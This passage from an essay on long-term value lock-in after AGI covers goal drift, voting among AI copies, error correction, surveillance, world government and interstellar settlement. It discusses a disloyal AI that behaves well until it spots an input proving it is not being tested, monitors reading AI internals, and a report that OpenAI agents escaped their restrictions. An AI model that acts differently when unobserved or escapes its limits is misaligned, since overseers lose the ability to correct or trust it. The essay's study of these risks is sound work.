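Most systems wouldn't have to interpret the constitution themselves. A central group of stored minds could do that, and everyone else would only need to want to follow its rulings and ask for one in unfamiliar cases. If each system interpreted the constitution itself, their interpretations might slowly diverge until the systems came into conflict. A central group would be a single point of failure, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

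The central minds would still have to learn about each new case, and under MacAskill's plan to consult a freshly loaded AGI, a slanted briefing could determine the verdict. An institution could load many copies and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others. If the verdict depended on the order of the arguments, the copies would probably agree that something had gone wrong. The institution could also give an uninformed copy a faithful summary of what a well-informed copy now wanted. If the uninformed copy was confident that this broke a rule it had never wanted anyone to break, the institution would treat the change as drift.

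In this last check, an uninformed copy can notice that values have changed, but it can't always tell corruption from moral learning. Many people in the past would have rejected a summary of modern morality just as confidently. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would suppress both corruption and moral learning, although they hope many institutions would want to be open to reflection.

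Testing would help to find systems whose goals had already drifted. Testers could put a system through simulated crises and, if they were at least as clever as the system, work out how it might recognise a test and remove the clues. But some situations are hard to fake. For example, nobody can now factor certain very large numbers, so a disloyal system could behave well until someone showed it the factors and it knew that it wasn't in an ordinary test. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems closely whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and reading their internal computations to look for disloyal intentions. A monitor might watch only a few chosen parts of a system's thinking, to detect a change of goals without learning about the argument that caused it. All this requires much better tools for understanding AI systems than exist today. The researchers think it more likely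 than not that an institution could eventually develop these tools if it chose its systems partly for being easy to understand.

Finally, the institution could put important decisions to a vote. Suppose it consults 101 copies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having drifted, independently of the others. A drifted majority needs at least 51 of them. The chance of that is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to 101,

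which is about 1 in 10^73. For practical purposes, the majority never errs.

The majority's reliability depends almost entirely on the copies making their mistakes independently. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that something misleads every copy at once, the majority will be wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, however many copies there are. Copies of one mind have the same blind spots, so an argument that misleads one may well mislead all of them. Briefing them differently would help if the order of the arguments caused the mistake, but not if every adequate briefing had to include the misleading argument. The institution could use minds of different designs, which would share fewer flaws, but they might also interpret the constitution differently from the start and so could preserve what the founders wanted less exactly.

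The harm from such mistakes depends on whether they accumulate. If 1 per cent of rulings are wrong but every new case goes to freshly loaded originals, about 1 per cent will still be wrong after a million years, which would be tolerable. But if a mistaken majority can alter the originals or the rules for consulting them, one mistake can affect everything that follows. To give the original values a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the institution would have to keep the risk of such a mistake down to about 1 in 100,000 per century. So the founders should probably ensure that no ordinary decision can alter the stored originals, although this would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in them.

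### The price of not inquiring

An institution that still feared drift could forbid the inquiries that seemed to cause it, as a government might to protect a religious doctrine. If judging a case properly required a forbidden argument, the institution could choose an option that was safe but not the best. It could even halt technological progress so that no new kind of case ever came up.

The obvious objection is that refusing to learn makes an institution less competent. Officials who start afresh every morning can't build up experience, and an institution that has stopped studying technology may not recognise a new weapon. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a civilisation that stops too early may be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The institution would also have to decide which inquiries were dangerous without pursuing them far enough to find out.

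A dominant institution could probably withstand the loss, because it would have no rivals and could stop anyone else from inventing new weapons. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that technological progress is very likely to cause drift by itself, so such an institution might ban only moral philosophy and continue its engineering. But new technology would produce copied minds and other cases that the constitution didn't foresee. Without moral philosophy, the institution would have to settle these cases by some crude rule, and the results might differ greatly from what the founders wanted.

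### What tests on present models can show

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents built on language models keep to their goals. *Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent is given a goal and trades stocks, some of which fit that goal and some a competing one. The agent drifts by action if it buys the wrong stocks or saves money it should invest. In some versions, it has to pursue a different, instrumental goal for a while and then return to the original. It drifts by inaction if it fails to sell the stocks it bought while pursuing the instrumental goal. Drift by inaction is easy to overlook. It also happens in politics, as when a government suspends a right during an emergency and never restores it.

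The experiment measures whether an agent keeps following a goal it was given for the task, not whether training has given it lasting values of its own or whether those values survive further training. Clearing the agent's memory and repeating its instructions would presumably remove much of this kind of drift, which fits the proposal to reset systems often.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests how agents act when values conflict. Its 4,335 tasks, set in 394 simulated environments from 16 domains, cover 332 dimensions of value from 28 value systems. In one comparison, four mainstream models faced the same dilemmas both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model often showed very different values in the two formats.

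The model is the same in both forms, so this isn't drift. A multiple-choice answer may also be a poor measure of anybody's values. But the result suggests a problem for anyone who plans to preserve values by storing a model's weights. If the values an agent acts on depend partly on the software around the model, the founders would have to preserve that software and the way people use it too. They would also have to test the agent at work, since its answers about the constitution might not predict how it would enforce it.

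Neither study can show much about whether an agent would keep its goals for a million years, because the systems are not AGI and nobody designed them to be permanent. Even if researchers watched 10,000 independent runs and saw no drift, they could be 95 per cent confident only that drift occurs in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. An institution that made one such run a day would make 365 million of them in a million years, and more than 100,000 of those could still drift. To justify more confidence than that, researchers would also need to understand why a system keeps its goals.

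## Can competition between value systems be stopped?

Even if an institution stopped its own values from drifting, those values could still disappear, because a rival that grew slightly faster would eventually hold nearly everything. Assadi discusses three conditions that might each prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a large advantage for defenders. He doubts that people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them. Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argue that competition might continue without changing values much.

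### World government

Assadi starts from Max Weber's definition of the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence in its territory. A government with that monopoly over all of civilisation could ban a practice that gives an advantage to those who use it, such as unlimited copying of minds, and nobody could escape the ban by moving elsewhere. A world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but would not guarantee it, because the government might not use this power or might use it badly.

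A world government might form by consent. Countries with very different politics already regulate human cloning in similar ways, though nobody forces them to. But today's global bodies have little power to coerce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it thinks are trying to build weapons. A world government might also come from somewhere unexpected. Someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

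Uneven growth after AGI is probably the best reason to expect a world government. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. Assadi points out that a similar acceleration could take a country that starts at 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to about 95 per cent. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, because growth that keeps speeding up can turn a small lead into a decisive one.

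Suppose a country's first doubling of output takes twelve months, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. A rival follows the same path six months behind. When the rival sets out, the leader's economy is about 1.4 times the size of the rival's. Four and a half years after the leader started, it is nearly nine times the size, and five months later more than 400 times. With steady exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed the same.

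But this growth can't last, because on these assumptions output would become infinite after five years. The leader must reach some limit before then, and the rival would reach the same limit about six months later and catch up. The leader would therefore have to turn its advantage into lasting control fairly quickly, and it might hesitate to start a world war on such short notice.

Conquest has also required people. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that with capable AI and robots, a country's production and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. If he is right, a small country with a large lead could occupy a big one, which it could never have done with its own soldiers. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario, and his main concern is the concentration of power within countries.

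The best reason for doubt is that wealth doesn't reliably bring conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its wealth alone would. A coalition with 5 per cent of world output might be able to deter one with 95 per cent. The leader would then also need a way to stop nuclear missiles. Several countries could also accelerate at nearly the same time, especially if they copied or stole each other's technology, leaving none of them with much of a lead.

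### How a dominant institution would keep its position

If one institution became dominant, it would still have to prevent others from catching up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could do this by giving every essential job to aligned AI systems, from soldiering and administration to the production of energy and goods. A general strike would then do it no serious harm. To threaten it, opponents would have to do more than withhold their labor, and most of the things that would work are hard to hide.

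Opponents of the institution could build up military strength, but the institution would start far ahead and would probably notice long before they caught up. They could try to destroy it, but they would also have to destroy its spare copies all over the world. Or they could leave Earth without permission and found a rival civilisation. This would stop being a danger once the institution had claimed all the accessible resources in space.

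At the extreme, the institution could assign an AGI to watch each person all the time. The three researchers estimate the cost from the price of computing. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and could together perform 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain. At that price, constant watching would cost about $88,000 a year for one person and $700 trillion for eight billion people, more than six times the world's annual output.

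Computing prices have presumably fallen since 2022. The researchers cite historical declines of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If prices kept falling at those rates from 2022 to 2026, the same computing would now cost between about $1 and $5 an hour, though this is an extrapolation, not a market price. Even at $1 an hour, total surveillance would cost well over half of world output. For it to cost 1 per cent of today's output, the price of computing would have to fall about 640-fold from its 2022 level, which would take 11 years from 2022 at the faster rate and 36 at the slower one. Surveillance would also become more affordable if AGI made the world much richer.

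Universal surveillance would be unaffordable today but would probably become affordable soon after AGI. The institution might not need it, because it could use cheap programs to look for suspicious purchases or unusual use of computers, and save its more capable systems for the few cases that needed them. This gives people who fear tyranny more reason to worry, since the institution wouldn't have to wait until it could afford to watch everyone.

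Other AI systems would be harder to watch than people. A supervisor may not understand what a much more capable system is doing, so the institution would have to keep the best AI for itself, possibly by banning any system better than its own. It would also have to make sure nobody developed one in secret.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main doubt in this part of their argument is about cybersecurity. They suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide problems under a sufficiently centralised power, but not in a decentralised world. Spare copies wouldn't help against an attack on a flaw they all shared. Varied designs would help, but would be harder to keep loyal to the same values. It seems hard to say in advance how well this would work, and an institution meant to last for millions of years would have to avoid a fatal flaw throughout that time.

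### Coordination between independent powers

Independent powers might instead agree to limit their competition. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, found a way to share their fishing grounds, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later made their system famous. The fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into places far enough apart not to interfere with one another. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone got a turn at the good places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have occasionally managed something similar, as when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

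But Alanya's fishers could easily see who was in the wrong place, while countries often can't see what their rivals are doing. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, explains why even rational governments may then fail to reach a bargain that would benefit them all.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe the stronger country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the stronger country expects 50 from a war and the weaker expects 30. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is better for both. Now suppose each has secret weapons, so the stronger country puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent and the weaker puts its own at 60. The stronger country will demand at least 70 and the weaker at least 50, and no division of 100 can satisfy them both.

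Even with no secrets, the two countries may not be able to trust each other. If the stronger country takes 60 peacefully, the extra territory may raise its chance of winning a later war to 80 per cent. The weaker country would then expect only 10 from fighting, so its rival could make new demands until it had almost nothing left. Foreseeing this, the weaker country may prefer to fight now for an expected 30. Both would be better off if the stronger country could commit to not asking for more, but no court can enforce that promise.

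AI systems might be able to stop this competition by enforcing a compromise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that powers with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between those values, then give the systems enough military force to uphold it. Assadi discusses a similar proposal for "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without further orders from the countries that built them. In the example, the stronger country could no longer use its new territory to extort the rest, because the army would refuse to carry out the threat.

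This also makes secrecy a more serious problem, because each side has to be sure its rival has no other armed forces hidden. Even if inspectors could read an AI system's goals from its weights, as MacAskill's treaties would require, that wouldn't help them find a secret factory.

Assadi gives an example of how difficult it may be for rivals to build something together. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write code that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. In 2015 the task was to write a program for inspecting nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty, which was meant to output "yes" only if an object was similar enough to a real warhead. The winner's version secretly changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while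 keeping the real ones. A stricter programming language might have prevented this trick, but neural networks are much harder to read than ordinary code.

A simpler idea is for countries to deposit large sums that they lose if they break the agreement, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. This works only if a country stands to lose more than it would gain by cheating. When cheating might bring permanent control of the world, it is hard to imagine a large enough deposit.

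The best reason to expect strong coordination is that everyone has something to gain from it, so people will probably work hard on better ways to share information and make credible promises. Greater wealth might also help. It gives people more to steal from each other, but it also makes them care less about getting more, and on balance it may make conflict less attractive. But Assadi warns that the second effect depends on present human psychology. Competition could also favour agents who are never satisfied.

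The best reason for doubt is that the same progress may also improve methods of deception. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, their "code" may be no more transparent to them than human brains are to people.

If the treaty's AI systems controlled all serious military force, the arrangement would be hard to distinguish from a world government. Bostrom would presumably call it a singleton, and he counts the ability to solve such coordination problems as a reason to want a good one. Because its founders would have had to bargain with one another, it would probably represent more values than a government that began with conquest.

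### The AI industry in 2026

AI companies have recently had to decide how far to restrain themselves while their rivals keep going. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The theory of collective action would predict this of a company that expects its rivals to continue, since by pausing alone it would fall behind without slowing the industry much.

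In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment (Yeni Şafak, 2026, *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the American government on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

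So the companies accepted the measure that set them back least in the race, while the measure that would slow them down still depended on an agreement they hadn't reached. But competition didn't decide everything, since OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models after its agents had escaped their restrictions, and Meta delayed a release. These companies had selfish reasons to be careful, because an accident could bring lawsuits or regulation, and a pause of a few weeks would set them back much less than a permanent handicap. A few months in one industry are weak evidence about the next million years, but they suggest that even a small number of competitors, whose leaders say publicly that they would like to go slower, may find it difficult to do so without enforcement.

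### Territory that is cheap to hold

If defence were easy enough, societies could escape competition without having to agree to stop it. A society with a strong defensive advantage could give up growth, stop copying its citizens, or spend its time on poetry, and more ambitious neighbours couldn't take its territory. Assadi's historical example is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean that farmers couldn't reach for a long time.

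MacAskill thinks star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever first held them could keep them indefinitely. An attacker would have to bring its forces across light years, while the defender could use the energy of an entire star. In the long run, the expansion of the universe will put distant groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, making attacks between them impossible.

This would make the original distribution of star systems extremely important. If each system went to whoever reached it first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began could stay powerful forever. If a government auctioned the systems, the richest groups could stay powerful forever. MacAskill also thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technology. He estimates that in minutes or hours the sun produces enough energy to send small spacecraft at nearly the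 speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy they could reach.

But nobody knows whether the most advanced weapons will favour defenders. Castles and trenches both gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. A star can't move out of the way, and a defender might be unable to stop an object travelling at nearly the speed of light. An attacker that could destroy a star system but not capture it could still demand part of the system's resources by threatening to destroy it.

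Even very easy defence would be only a partial remedy. It would protect the values people still had when it began, and decades or centuries of competition might already have changed those. It also would not stop the race for empty oases in Hanson's model. And a society that could keep outsiders away from its star system would still need a government or an agreement to stop its own members from competing with one another.

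### What the three conditions imply about probability

Assadi combines the conditions in a formula. Let W mean that a world government exists, C that there is strong coordination, and D that there is a strong defensive advantage. Then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no C | no W) × P(no D | no W and no C).

The vertical bar means "given that". Assadi gives no figures, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose the chance of no world government is 50 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government is 60 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if there is neither is 50 per cent. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. Assadi would lower it to allow for the chance that people die out or lose control to AI systems first. If that chance were 20 per cent, the bound would fall to 0.12.

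The result is a lower bound because, for instance, a world government might exist but fail to control competition. The formula is most useful as a check on confidence. To get the bound below 1 per cent, someone would have to consider each condition about 78 per cent likely even if the earlier ones had failed, or be about 99 per cent sure of one of them. Neither seems reasonable on present evidence. The conditional probabilities also matter because a failure of coordination could make a defensive advantage less likely. If progress in deception had ruined every attempt at a treaty, for example, it might also have produced better surprise attacks.

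The bound holds only if an evolutionary future would be inevitable when all three conditions were absent, which Assadi states as an assumption. If competition might leave values much as they were, the formula needs a fourth factor for the chance that competition would lead to a future almost nobody would have chosen. If that chance were one third, the illustrative 15 per cent would fall to 5 per cent.

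### Whether competition has to change values

Assadi traces this reply to Shulman, who made it in 2012. Suppose one group of colonists wants only to spread, and another wants to fill the universe with happy beings. If the second group is patient, it won't stop to create happiness along the way, because it can create far more in the end by spreading as fast as possible and making its happy beings later. Both groups therefore behave the same way while they are spreading, so selection barely favors one over the other.

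The second group might still be very slightly slower, perhaps because it has to carry a description of what it wants. But such a tiny difference wouldn't matter, because space is expanding and the groups could reach only galaxies within a few billion light years. Suppose they start ten light years apart, and the second is slower by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, it would have fallen behind by only a hundredth of a light year. The faster group could surround it and take nearly everything only if they could travel much farther. After a trillion trillion light years, for example, the second group would be a trillion light years behind.

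A bigger handicap would matter, however. A group that travelled 1 per cent more slowly than a rival would be 100 million light years behind by the time the rival had travelled ten billion light years. The reply therefore works only for values that barely handicap a group while the competition lasts.

Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, makes a related argument about wealth. He observes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, but thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this, so that the distribution soon after human-level AI arrives has very long-lasting effects. He starts from a simple model in which people mostly use this year's resources to produce next year's, and whichever values control the existing resources also control the new ones. If every set of values earned the same return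 and saved the same proportion, each would keep its share of resources forever.

Christiano calls this model naive and says it doesn't fit the evidence. One obvious reason is that owners of wealth have always relied on human workers and heirs, who have values of their own. If owners could instead use AI systems with exactly the same goals as theirs, the model would become more realistic. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that the systems would have to be equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals were. In that case, values might stop outcompeting one another even without a world government.

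In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano applies the idea to people who haven't yet decided what they want. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever ideas help them win and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. He would like them to be able to think, learn and argue at their own pace. A worldwide pause in competition would allow this but would be hard to arrange. The alternative is for each person or community to have AI systems that compete on its behalf, protect it from manipulation and violence, and gather resources it can use for any purpose later.

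A commenter on the post asks whether deliberation has progressed this far only because of competition. Rulers have tolerated awkward scientists partly because rival rulers would benefit from the same discoveries, and a sect with false beliefs about farming will eventually go hungry. A community whose AI systems supplied all its needs could go on believing almost anything. People who escaped competition would therefore need another way to notice their mistakes, though this doesn't show that competition leads to good values.

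### Values that cannot wait

Shulman and Christiano's reply is most convincing for goals that an agent can put off. Many things people care about can't be put off, and it helps to consider what an agent would give up by pursuing each of them.

Consumption in the present is the clearest case. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent a year, but one spends a fifth of her return on enjoying life. Her wealth grows at 4 per cent and her rival's at 5. With continuous growth, the rival will be about 22,000 times as rich after a thousand years, whatever the rival is saving for. Competition would therefore leave a wide variety of distant goals, but it would remove people who, like most people alive today, cared mainly about their own lifetimes.

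Leisure might survive among owners but disappear among workers, who could outnumber them by billions to one. The owner of a large estate could go fishing every day while AI systems ran it for her. The estate would lose only the cost of her upkeep, which would be a shrinking fraction of the total. A digital worker who rested one day in ten would produce roughly 10 per cent less than a copy who didn't, so employers would have a reason to run the copy instead.

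An agent that values consciousness could also, in principle, use unconscious machines while it had to compete, then create conscious beings when it was safe. This plan works only if the agent in control at the end still wants consciousness. The outsourcers in Bostrom's scenario gradually replace the parts of themselves that make decisions, so there might be nobody left to carry out the plan. The agent's goals would also have to stay stable through a long period in which it never acted on them ("Can an artificial agent keep its goals while it learns?").

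Moral objections to copying are the hardest case for the reply. Someone who believes it is wrong to create a mind merely to work can't follow that rule by breaking it now and obeying it later. If she obeys it now, she grows more slowly than people who don't, for as long as the competition lasts. The same is true of rules against deceiving people or attacking peaceful neighbours, although a reputation for honesty can sometimes be an advantage. Ordinary morality contains many rules that apply at the time of acting, so an agent can't postpone following them as it can postpone spending money.

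Selection would thus act on how agents pursue their goals even if it did not act on the goals themselves. It would favour patient agents who judged actions only by their results. A future that such agents controlled might contain many different values, and some might be very good. But it would leave out most of the values people now live by, which may be enough to make it an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense.

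How much it left out would depend on how long the competition lasted. A scrupulous power at the same disadvantage as the investor who enjoyed life would still be more than a third of its rival's size after a century, but not after a thousand years. Patient agents also need the competition to end, because otherwise they may never get to spend their resources on what they want. Assadi notes that groups could compete hard at first and turn to their own values once they were safe. This is possible only if a defensive advantage, an agreement or a shortage of new territory eventually makes them safe.

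## How long could a fixed set of values last?

An institution that had outlasted its rivals, and whose AI systems kept their goals, would still have to survive every other threat that arose over a million years. Nobody can rule out failure altogether, so asking how low its failure rate would have to be for its values to last that long is more useful than asking whether they would be permanent.

### Permanence as a failure rate

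If an institution runs the same small risk p of losing its values every year, the values survive n years with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, which would already be impressive by historical standards, p has to be about 7 in 10,000. For a million years, it has to be about 7 in 10 million, and for a trillion years, a million times smaller still.

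When risks from different sources are small, the total risk is roughly their sum, so the largest one matters most. If an institution has a yearly risk of 1 in a billion from drift and 1 in a million from natural disasters, eliminating drift would reduce its total risk by only about a thousandth.

Nobody knows what p would be. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. They should put the institution's chance of lasting a million years at about 50 per cent, because it will almost certainly last if the lower figure is right. Using the average of the two figures, about 1 in 2,000, would be a mistake, since an institution that failed at that rate would have practically no chance of lasting that long. Similarly, the Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman calls an institution "50% likely to be very stable" if there is a 50 per cent chance that its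 true risk of failure is tiny. The poor record of past institutions is a reason to give the higher figure more weight, but it doesn't make a very long life almost impossible.

### Keeping the data intact

Storage is the easiest part of the problem to analyse. Suppose the founders' goals take up 10^15 bits, about 125 terabytes. Each copy of a bit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping each year, independently of the others. Once a year, a machine compares the copies of every bit and corrects any that disagree with the majority.

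With 11 copies, the majority is wrong only if at least six copies of the same bit flip in the same year. The chance of that is about C(11, 6) × (10^−4)^6, or 4.6 × 10^−22, for each bit each year. With 10^15 bits over a billion years, there are 10^24 chances for such an error, so the institution should expect about 460 of them.

| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in 10^15 bits over a billion years |
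|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^16, or about 30 per bit |
| 7 | 3.5 billion |
| 11 | 460 |
| 21 | 3.5 × 10^−15 |

With three copies, the data would be meaningless long before the end of the period, but with 21, the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 280 trillion. That reliability depends on regular repairs. If nobody compared a set of 11 copies for a thousand years, that lapse alone would leave roughly 200 billion wrong bits.

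The protection from keeping many copies also depends on the copies failing independently, as does a vote among copies of an AI system. Suppose an event that ruins every copy at once happens on average once in a billion years. The chance of losing everything within a billion years is then 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent, whether there are 11 copies or 11 million. A flaw in the program that compares the copies could cause such a loss, as could a saboteur with access to every site. Once an institution has a few dozen copies, it should therefore spend its effort on finding what could destroy them all at once.

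Whole copies are also a wasteful way to protect data. The noisy-channel theorem, which the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948, gives the least extra storage that a long message needs. If each stored bit flips independently with probability p, engineers can make the chance of error as small as they like, as long as they store more than 1 / (1 − H(p)) bits for each bit of the message, where

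H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

For p = 1 in 10,000, the institution needs, in principle, only about 0.15 per cent more storage, compared with 2,000 per cent more for 21 full copies. Even if one bit in ten flipped, it would need less than double the original storage. The theorem doesn't show how to construct such a code, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that the best current codes come close to the limit.

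An institution also has to compute, and a mistake in one step can spoil every later step. In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer out of unreliable parts. In the simplest version, several pieces of hardware perform each step, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next. The error rate falls exponentially as hardware is added, so a computation of w operations needs around w × log w operations in total to keep its overall error rate constant. If an institution went from 10^15 operations to 10^30, the overhead on each operation would only double. The parts must still be fairly reliable, because the hardware that picks the most common answer can fail too.

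Both methods need discrete data. If a memory cell meant to hold 0 or 1 drifts to 0.9, a circuit can reset it to 1. If 0.9 were also a valid value, the circuit couldn't detect the error, and small errors would build up. This requirement probably won't be an obstacle, because nearly all AI systems already use discrete numbers and a digital computer can imitate an analogue one as precisely as anyone needs. Error correction for quantum computers is less advanced, but Finnveden and his co-authors know of no credible reason why AGI would need them.

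It is harder to guarantee that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all its bits together, and no code can recover them from the wreckage. The values can survive such an accident if copies are stored in many places, as MacAskill proposes, and the institution replaces each copy it loses. Accidents on this scale are also hard to miss, so a damaged site is unlikely to keep working with slightly altered values. The remaining threats are worldwide catastrophes, deliberate attacks and drift. Error correction can't prevent drift that comes from processing new information correctly ("Can an artificial agent keep its goals while it learns?").

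### Natural disasters

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the risk of a natural existential catastrophe, including a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. For an even chance of avoiding one for a billion years, the risk per century would have to be about 1,400 times lower.

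These figures give a 63 per cent chance of disaster, which is too low to support picture A, on which humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years. The case for A therefore has to rest mainly on dangers that people create. If those added a risk of just 1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting a million years would be less than 1 in 10^43. A civilisation that lasts that long must have kept such dangers under control for nearly the whole time, which requires a good deal of stability. Similarly, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if preventing worldwide destruction requires a lot of surveillance, any civilisation that wants to survive will have to maintain it, whether or not it wants to fix its values.

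A civilisation of machines might be much harder to destroy than a human one. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because they throw up dust that blocks sunlight for years, which kills plants and then the animals that depend on them. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. A large enough asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but the largest to hit in the last 100 million years, which killed the dinosaurs, did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. Future technology could probably also detect and deflect asteroids.

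Pandemic diseases would not infect machines, and computer viruses seem unlikely to evolve on their own in a carefully run system. Biological viruses evolve because copying errors create variation, but error correction in computers could remove nearly all such errors. Some variation would remain because AI systems would do different jobs and have different experiences, but frequently resetting the systems would limit it.

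But Ord's figure is about humans, and nobody has a comparable record for machines. A violent solar storm would do little direct harm to people but could damage electrical equipment over a large part of the planet. A disaster might also end a lock-in without destroying any archives, if it disabled so many robots that the surviving people could take power before the institution recovered. Still, an institution could prepare for these dangers, and most of the known natural threats to humanity work by destroying its food supply, which machines would not need. A well-prepared machine civilisation would probably face a lower natural risk than people do now, though nobody can say how much lower.

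### Leaving the Earth

The Sun would eventually end any lock-in confined to Earth, unless the institution could alter the Sun or move the planet. As the Sun grows brighter, Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in about 1 to 2 billion years, though machines might last longer. The Sun will probably swallow the planet in 7 to 8 billion years.

To stop depending on the Sun, an institution would only need to settle a few neighbouring solar systems and keep them in contact. Two systems five light years apart could exchange a question and an answer in ten years. The institution could then survive a disaster that destroyed a whole planet, so it would have removed some of the shared causes of failure that extra copies on Earth couldn't protect against.

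Settling the whole Milky Way would test the stability of a fixed set of values much more severely. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a colony at one edge that asked the other for a ruling would wait about 200,000 years for an answer. Each region would therefore need its own interpreters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is compatible with lock-in, because every expedition could carry the same stable values. Distant colonies might develop different methods of pursuing those values, but they could carry identical rules for settling any differences when they met.

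Even so, some colonies would probably lose their original values. Suppose there are a billion colonies, and each independently has a one in a million chance of losing its values during some long period. On average, a thousand of them will. The chance that all of them will is negligible, so spreading out makes complete failure much less likely, but it also makes some failures almost certain. How much harm a thousand stray colonies could do would depend on whether their neighbours could contain them before they reached empty territory.

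Distance also does not protect against a flaw that every copy of the original AGI shares. Colonies that had never communicated might all make the same discovery in physics or philosophy that leads them to abandon their goals. The founders would need to find such flaws before the ships left, because a later correction, even sent at the speed of light, might never reach the fastest ships or might arrive after their goals had changed.

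### Other civilisations

An alien civilisation could be stronger than the institution when the two first meet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when such a meeting might happen with "loud" aliens, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy.

The estimate starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Suppose life has to pass through n very unlikely steps to reach our level. The chance that a planet completes them all in time T is then proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. The smallest stars may shine for around 20 trillion years, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we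 appeared early because loud aliens will soon fill the universe, and civilisations like ours can arise only before they do.

Astronomers have not seen any loud aliens, which is a reason to think that such aliens, if they exist, spread very fast. If they spread at close to the speed of light, their light reaches a planet only shortly before they do. Most places from which someone could see them are then already under their control, so few independent observers can see them.

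On these assumptions, Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that our descendants could meet some in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In two scenarios they work out in detail, the chance of a meeting reaches 1 per cent only after 6 million years in one and 19 million in the other. If they are right, aliens pose little threat to a lock-in over a million years but a serious threat over a billion. These dates assume that our descendants also expand. In the model, an institution that stayed at home would have at least twice as long before anyone reached it.

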